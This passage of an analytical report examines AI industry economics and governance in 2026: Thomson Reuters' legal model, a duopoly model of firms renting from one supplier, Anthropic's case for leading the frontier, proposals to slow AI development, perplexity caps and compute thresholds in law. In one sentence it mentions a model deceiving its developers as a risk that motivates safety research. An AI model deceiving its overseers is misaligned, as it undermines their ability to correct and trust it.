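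Thomson also showed more forgetting than Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Its scores for coding, factual accuracy and robustness all fell, and robustness fell by more than coding, yet they call coding the only area with mild forgetting.

In blind comparisons across more than 3,000 conversations, experts preferred Thomson's answers overall to those of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its lead was clear on legal questions, but the results on general questions were mixed. Thomson could also search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while the other systems could search only the web. The study is good evidence that customers get better legal answers from Thomson Reuters, but it doesn't show that training Thomson was necessary, because another company's model with the same databases might have done as well.

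Thomson Reuters itself uses the model for only 5% to 10% of the AI work in CoCounsel, mostly to read large numbers of documents, such as all the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. Claude, OpenAI's models, Gemini and some smaller models do the rest.

At that level of use, the savings probably don't justify the project yet. Suppose Thomson costs 75% less to use than the models it replaces, and the company wants its $40 million back within three years. The company would have to save $13.3 million a year, on work that would cost $17.8 million with rented models. If that $17.8 million is a tenth of CoCounsel's model bill, the whole bill would be $178 million a year, which seems very high for one product. The investment makes more sense if Thomson takes over more of the work, or if the company can reuse most of what it built when it trains the next version.

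The other expected benefit is independence. Thomson Reuters can keep its model for as long as it likes, decide when to update it and run it without sending clients' documents to an AI lab. Chen and colleagues argue that later versions can start from the company's own previous model, making it less dependent on Alibaba over time. That would protect Thomson Reuters if Alibaba stopped publishing weights. But a company that keeps building on the same base misses the improvements in newer ones, which is why C3 starts again from a newer base each time.

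### Two rivals with one supplier

Thomson Reuters and Harvey make competing legal assistants, and both companies have built on OpenAI's models. Qian and colleagues use them as the example for a mathematical model of two companies that rent AI models from the same provider.

The provider charges a fee w each time a customer uses the AI model and a fee t for each unit of data a company uses to fine-tune it. Each company then chooses how much data to use, V. Its product's quality is q = α + V, where α is the quality of the AI model before fine-tuning. Finally, the companies set their own prices, p. Demand for the first company's product is

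d₁ = 1 − p₁ − a(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + b(q₁ − q₂).

Here a measures how readily customers leave for a cheaper product, and b how readily they leave for a better one. The first company's profit is

(p₁ − w)d₁ − tV₁ − cV₁²,

where the last term is the cost of preparing the data. It rises faster than the amount of data. The provider collects both fees from both companies and pays kV² for the computing each company's fine-tuning takes.

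The table gives the solutions to these equations for α = 9 and c = k = 2. In the first column, the companies serve separate customers. In the other columns, they compete on price alone (a = 1) or on quality alone (b = 1).

| | Separate customers | Price competition | Quality competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for each use, w | 5.00 | 5.11 | 4.62 |
| Fee for fine-tuning data, t | 0.91 | 0.08 | 3.08 |
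| Data each company uses, V | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Price to customers, p | 7.73 | 6.89 | 7.69 |
| Profit of each company | 6.6 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Provider's profit | 27.3 | 35.7 | 30.8 |

In this example, both kinds of competition help the provider and hurt the companies. When the companies compete on price, they sell more, so the provider earns more from their use of its model. When they compete on quality, each fine-tunes more to get ahead, but neither does because the other fine-tunes more too. The provider, meanwhile, more than triples its fee for the fine-tuning both feel they need.

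Qian and colleagues prove that, under their model's assumptions, stronger competition on quality always lowers the two companies' profits and raises the provider's. Price competition has less predictable effects, and can even raise the companies' profits if the provider cuts its fees enough to keep them fine-tuning. Cheaper computing always benefits the provider and the final customers, but it can hurt the companies when computing is initially expensive, because they fine-tune more and the extra costs exceed the gains.

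If a company's rivals rent the same model and can fine-tune it equally well, the company therefore can't expect to keep the benefit of fine-tuning. The two companies in the equations have equally good data, but Thomson Reuters has decades of legal material that competitors can't easily copy, so it might keep more of the gain.

The equations also omit the companies' option to switch to another lab or train an open-weight model, which limits what any provider can charge. Thomson Reuters has used Thomson to replace both of OpenAI's fees with its own computing costs for part of its work. Even if Thomson never handles most of CoCounsel's requests, Thomson Reuters can cite it as an alternative when negotiating the price of the rest.

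### Using several suppliers

Many companies already rent models from more than one lab. According to a chart in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), 81% of large companies use three or more families of models, up from 68%. These figures are weaker evidence than an independent survey would be, because Messer, an entrepreneur who argues that companies should avoid depending on any one lab, supplied the chart for an opinion article. They do fit what Thomson Reuters does in CoCounsel.

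A company with three suppliers may still find it hard to replace one, because it may use Claude for coding, GPT for customer service and Gemini for documents, with separate prompts and connections for each. Messer compares the risk to companies' dependence on Oracle's databases. Any database could run standard SQL, the common language for querying data, but Oracle also offered its own language, PL/SQL, which was faster and did more. Companies wrote decades of business rules in PL/SQL and would have had to rewrite them to leave Oracle. Agent-building tools that work with only one lab's models could make it similarly hard to leave that lab.

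Thomson Reuters' $40 million should also make it easier to switch between rented models. The company has tests that can detect when a model gets better at law and worse at something else. It can run the same tests on each new model a lab releases and give each job to the model that does it best for the price.

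## Anthropic's argument for leading, and who shapes AI development

Thomson Reuters can choose which models CoCounsel uses, but it has no say in how OpenAI or Anthropic trains them. Anthropic says one reason it trains frontier models is to influence how people build AI. It thinks AI could cause a catastrophe and that a careful lab can do more to prevent one if it is among the leaders.

### The case for leading

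The case in Anthropic's own documents has three parts:

1. Research on AI safety needs frontier models.
2. A leading lab can influence its rivals' practices and public policy.
3. Selling models pays for the research and adds to the influence.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some safety research requires large models. Some of the most serious problems, such as a model deceiving its developers, may appear only in models near human ability. Some safety methods also need a large model. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, which a weak model does badly. Anthropic also expects that if large models are very dangerous, only work with them could show this convincingly.

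This argument supports having access to a frontier model, which doesn't require training one. Outside researchers had little access in 2023, but they can now download models about six months behind the frontier and change them as they like. Anthropic has also begun to work with *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who examine its models with access similar to an employee's. Training a frontier model still helps because researchers can experiment with the training itself, but the advantage is smaller than it was.

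Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the company's influence on rivals a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how it works in recruiting. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He thinks a lab that isn't leading can do this too, but less effectively.

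The best example of a frontier developer influencing its competitors is probably the policy Anthropic published in September 2023, which tied more capable models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic deserves only part of the credit.

Anthropic makes its money from Claude. It says in the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave that commercial success lets it study frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. Donations would hardly cover the billions of dollars a year it spends on computing for research and training.

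### The critics' reply

Critics reply that another leading lab makes every lab go faster. When Anthropic releases a better model, OpenAI has a reason to bring its next one forward, and investors have a reason to fund both companies. If AI safety is very hard, the lost time could matter more than anything Anthropic learns. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic accepts that safety may be that hard and that the right response might then be to help halt progress. It also warns that the signs of this might be hard to spot, so a lab could learn too late that it should have stopped.

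The disagreement depends on whether Anthropic's research and example reduce risk by more than its presence raises it by speeding up development. Nobody has measured either effect, but a rough calculation illustrates the comparison. If each month of extra preparation removes 1% of the remaining risk, and Anthropic's presence brings dangerous models forward by six months, the risk is about 6% higher than it would have been (1/0.99⁶ ≈ 1.06). Anthropic's research and example would then have to reduce the risk by about 6% to offset the increase.

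Critics also expect commercial pressure to change Anthropic. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It now needs fast-growing sales to pay for its computing contracts. In 2023 it promised to develop models beyond certain levels of capability only if it could meet matching safety standards. In February 2026 *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped that promise. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors carried on. He may be right, but critics had expected a lab in a race to reason this way.

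Amodei shares some of this worry. In January 2026 he named AI companies as the next source of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control data centres and frontier models and have daily contact with many millions of users (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

Amodei answers the critics that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that stopping would let authoritarian states build it first. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety.

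Holding back Claude Mythos Preview is weak evidence of this, since sales more than doubled in the same quarter. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is better evidence. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic put off the start of pre-training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. If Anthropic eventually loses even a tenth of six weeks' sales because of the delay, that will be about $0.9 billion at October's pace.

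### Calls to slow down in 2026

Several proposals to slow AI development, made between July and November 2026, are a good test of whether leaders can influence policy.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Willison reports that more than 1,300 people eventually signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted a way to slow down later and weren't asking for a slowdown yet.

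Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the labs turned to the government. Every lab might prefer a slower race, but a lab that slows down alone loses customers to the others.

On 12 September Amodei published a plan for pacing frontier AI development. Within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all publicly supported it (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Few people outside a leading lab could have got that response. But Altman had already talked in July about the need to slow down, so Amodei didn't have to change Altman's mind.

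Seventeen days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as the solution.

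On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation, and Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become.

| Proposal | Main requests | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, July | US support for international work on tools for pacing | No agreed tools |
| Amodei, September | Embedded evaluators, joint pacing by democracies, coordination with China | Anthropic has evaluators, and six companies have endorsed outside evaluation; the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |
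| Amodei, November | Laws requiring risk assessments, audits, evaluators and a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build the next; government power to block training | No law; Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Shared limits on AI's ability relative to people, with proof of safeguards before each is raised | No agreed limits; Anthropic has published figures for the measure OpenAI suggested |

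Companies have so far adopted the parts that cost them least. Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, though a longer wait would be expensive for Anthropic while its rivals have none.

Amodei also accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. If a 90-day wait delayed every new generation of models by three months and Chinese developers kept their pace, two generations would use up six of those seven months. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because labs could still train models during the wait without the newest model's help.

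Congress has not passed any of this into law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports no new laws eleven weeks after the September essay, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Other federal efforts are voluntary or unfinished. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary review of the strongest models before release, according to PPC Land. A bipartisan House draft that month would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, but House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

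Anthropic has made its own position worse. At the White House meeting in September, Amodei did not mention incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes an official as saying, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic says it informed the government once it had finished its reviews. Anthropic then drafted a safety bill that would have overridden state laws, although it had broadly opposed overriding them. One of its policy officials later withdrew parts of the bill.

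Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies that asked for them. He argues that large labs can absorb fixed costs that small developers can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for instance, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it on compliance, while Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue. His objection is much weaker if the rules apply only to the largest developers.

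Leaders have had a little more success abroad. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

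### Perplexity as a speed limit

Altman and Brockman want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. They suggest using perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki proposed in November, to set the limits. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, doubts that limits count as limits if they keep rising. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

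Four days later Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's results and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan finds perplexity useful in research for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees three problems with using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes a finished model capable, developers can game it easily, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. For example, a lab could keep its base model just inside the limit and use the compute it saved for post-training.

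Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same share applied to leading labs, a cap would slow their progress from 14 points a year to about 7. A gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take a little over three years instead of less than two. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer, particularly if labs put all their effort into post-training once they reached the cap.

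Only companies that train base models have figures to contribute to this discussion, so Salesforce has none. Microsoft joined by publishing scores for MAI-Base-2, so a company behind the leaders can take part if it trains on a large enough scale.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department shows how little a leading model helps when a government disagrees with its developer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of sensitive systems.

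The government made the two designations under different laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

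The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This complicates the case for leading, which depends on a developer's control over how its models behave. A government that sees that control as a threat can buy from another company. Within hours of the breakdown, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks and said its contract contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons. Outsiders can't easily check whether those limits are as strict as Anthropic's, but if they are, Anthropic's refusal may have helped to set a standard.

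Amodei said in March that the designation covered customers' use of Claude only in work for the Pentagon. An engineering company that used Claude to review drawings for both warships and ferries would therefore have to replace it only for the warships. But the company might prefer to use one model for both, in which case Anthropic would lose the ferry work too. The overall damage to Anthropic seems small, since its revenue kept growing quickly through September.

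Governments can also interrupt ordinary sales. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found it had similar capabilities. Companies that had just moved their products to Fable 5 needed another model during the suspension, even though neither they nor Anthropic had wanted to end the service.

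### Which developers the law covers

Europe and some American states already have binding rules for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Lawmakers can't measure danger directly, so most rules depend on how much computation went into a model, and sometimes also on the developer's revenue.

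| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model on the EU market | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | Also test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
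| California's SB 53, large developers | Also more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

Training computation is a poor guide to a model's capability when some developers are much more efficient than others. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European threshold but below the American ones. It estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, below all of them, although the two models score almost the same. The European Commission can add a model below the threshold to its list. California's law covers a developer once one of its models exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

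Salesforce has about $46 billion in annual revenue but trains no model of this size, so none of these duties apply to it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Cursor used nearly three times as much computation on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the Kimi base, and the total of 2.3 × 10²⁵ is above the systemic-risk threshold. Cursor could still argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose.

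Thomson Reuters probably falls below the one-third threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so its continued pre-training of a model with 17 billion active parameters on 200 billion tokens took about 2 × 10²² operations. If Alibaba trained the base model on 30 trillion tokens, that is less than 1% of the original computation. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but probably not enough to reach a third.

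The legal duties of companies that only build on models depend on how they use the models. In the EU, a company whose chatbot talks to the public generally has to tell people they are talking to a machine. Tools for sensitive decisions, such as choosing job applicants, will need risk management and human oversight. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed those requirements until December 2027 at the earliest. The law also helps these companies by requiring model developers to give them documentation of what a model can and can't do.

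Companies that build on other companies' models have a smaller part in writing the rules. They were among the nearly 1,000 participants who helped to prepare the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but only model developers had separate workshops with its drafters. In Washington, five of the six companies that signed the White House accord train models at or near the frontier, and the sixth, Nvidia, designs most of the chips. None of the six was mainly a customer for other companies' models. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple are much larger than Anthropic in most respects, but none signed.

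### What companies behind the frontier can influence

Large customers can change how a supplier operates by setting conditions. Apple got Google to run Siri's most demanding model on machines that accept only software Apple has approved, which is more than any regulator has required. Smaller customers can change a supplier's behavior only if many of them leave. For example, some disliked Claude Fable's data retention rules, and Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter, although stronger competition was probably the main reason.

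Companies that own a product also choose its default model, and most users never change a default. When Ramp's customers made cheaper models their default in the summer of 2026, the frontier models' share of tokens fell by several percentage points in just over a month. Amazon decides which models appear on Bedrock, and Apple decides which assistant answers when someone speaks to an iPhone. These choices affect which labs earn enough to train their next model. But a company that leaves out the best model may lose customers, so it has the most freedom to choose when several models are about equally good.

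Companies that don't train frontier models have more opportunity to shape technical standards. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools and data, to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. A shared protocol makes it easier for customers to switch models, which gives them good reason to help maintain it. Still, a leading lab wrote the protocol, and others joined after it had become popular.

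Open weights give other companies the most control. On 24 July 2026, four days before the employees' letter, model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations published a joint letter defending open weights. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, they argued that open weights make models easier to adapt, strengthen competition, and let customers avoid lock-in and keep control of what they build. Many companies already build on open-weight models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has counted more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to Xu and colleagues.

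The signers had a commercial interest in the outcome, since cloud companies earn money by running open models. They also didn't answer the main safety objection, that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic warned of the risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks that month and called for action against large-scale distillation, but said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Willison. A coalition like this can help keep existing models legal and available, but it can't make Anthropic or OpenAI publish the weights of their best models.

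A company that trains or retrains a model can also decide how it behaves. Thomson Reuters, for example, made its model much more politically neutral, which it couldn't have done to Claude. In *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), Microsoft AI invited the public to comment on a code of conduct for its MAI models. Microsoft can consult the public on how these models behave because it trains them itself. When it sells OpenAI's models through Copilot, it can add instructions and filters, but OpenAI has already chosen the model's basic behaviour. Microsoft isn't bound to follow the comments, though, and the code covers only the MAI models, so its effect on the rest of the industry depends on whether other companies copy it.

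Companies that don't train frontier models can't decide what the leading labs train. A hospital group might want a model that is better at admitting uncertainty, while the labs focus on coding agents because programmers' employers pay more. The hospital group can then adapt an open-weight model, pay a lab for custom work, or wait. Even Amazon, which has a large stake in Anthropic and a ten-year computing contract with it, has no ordinary vote on Anthropic's research.

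Companies that rent models also can't decide when a model comes out, and they usually learn of a delay when the lab announces it. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule for frontier models. The delay may make the models safer, but Anthropic's customers didn't make that decision.
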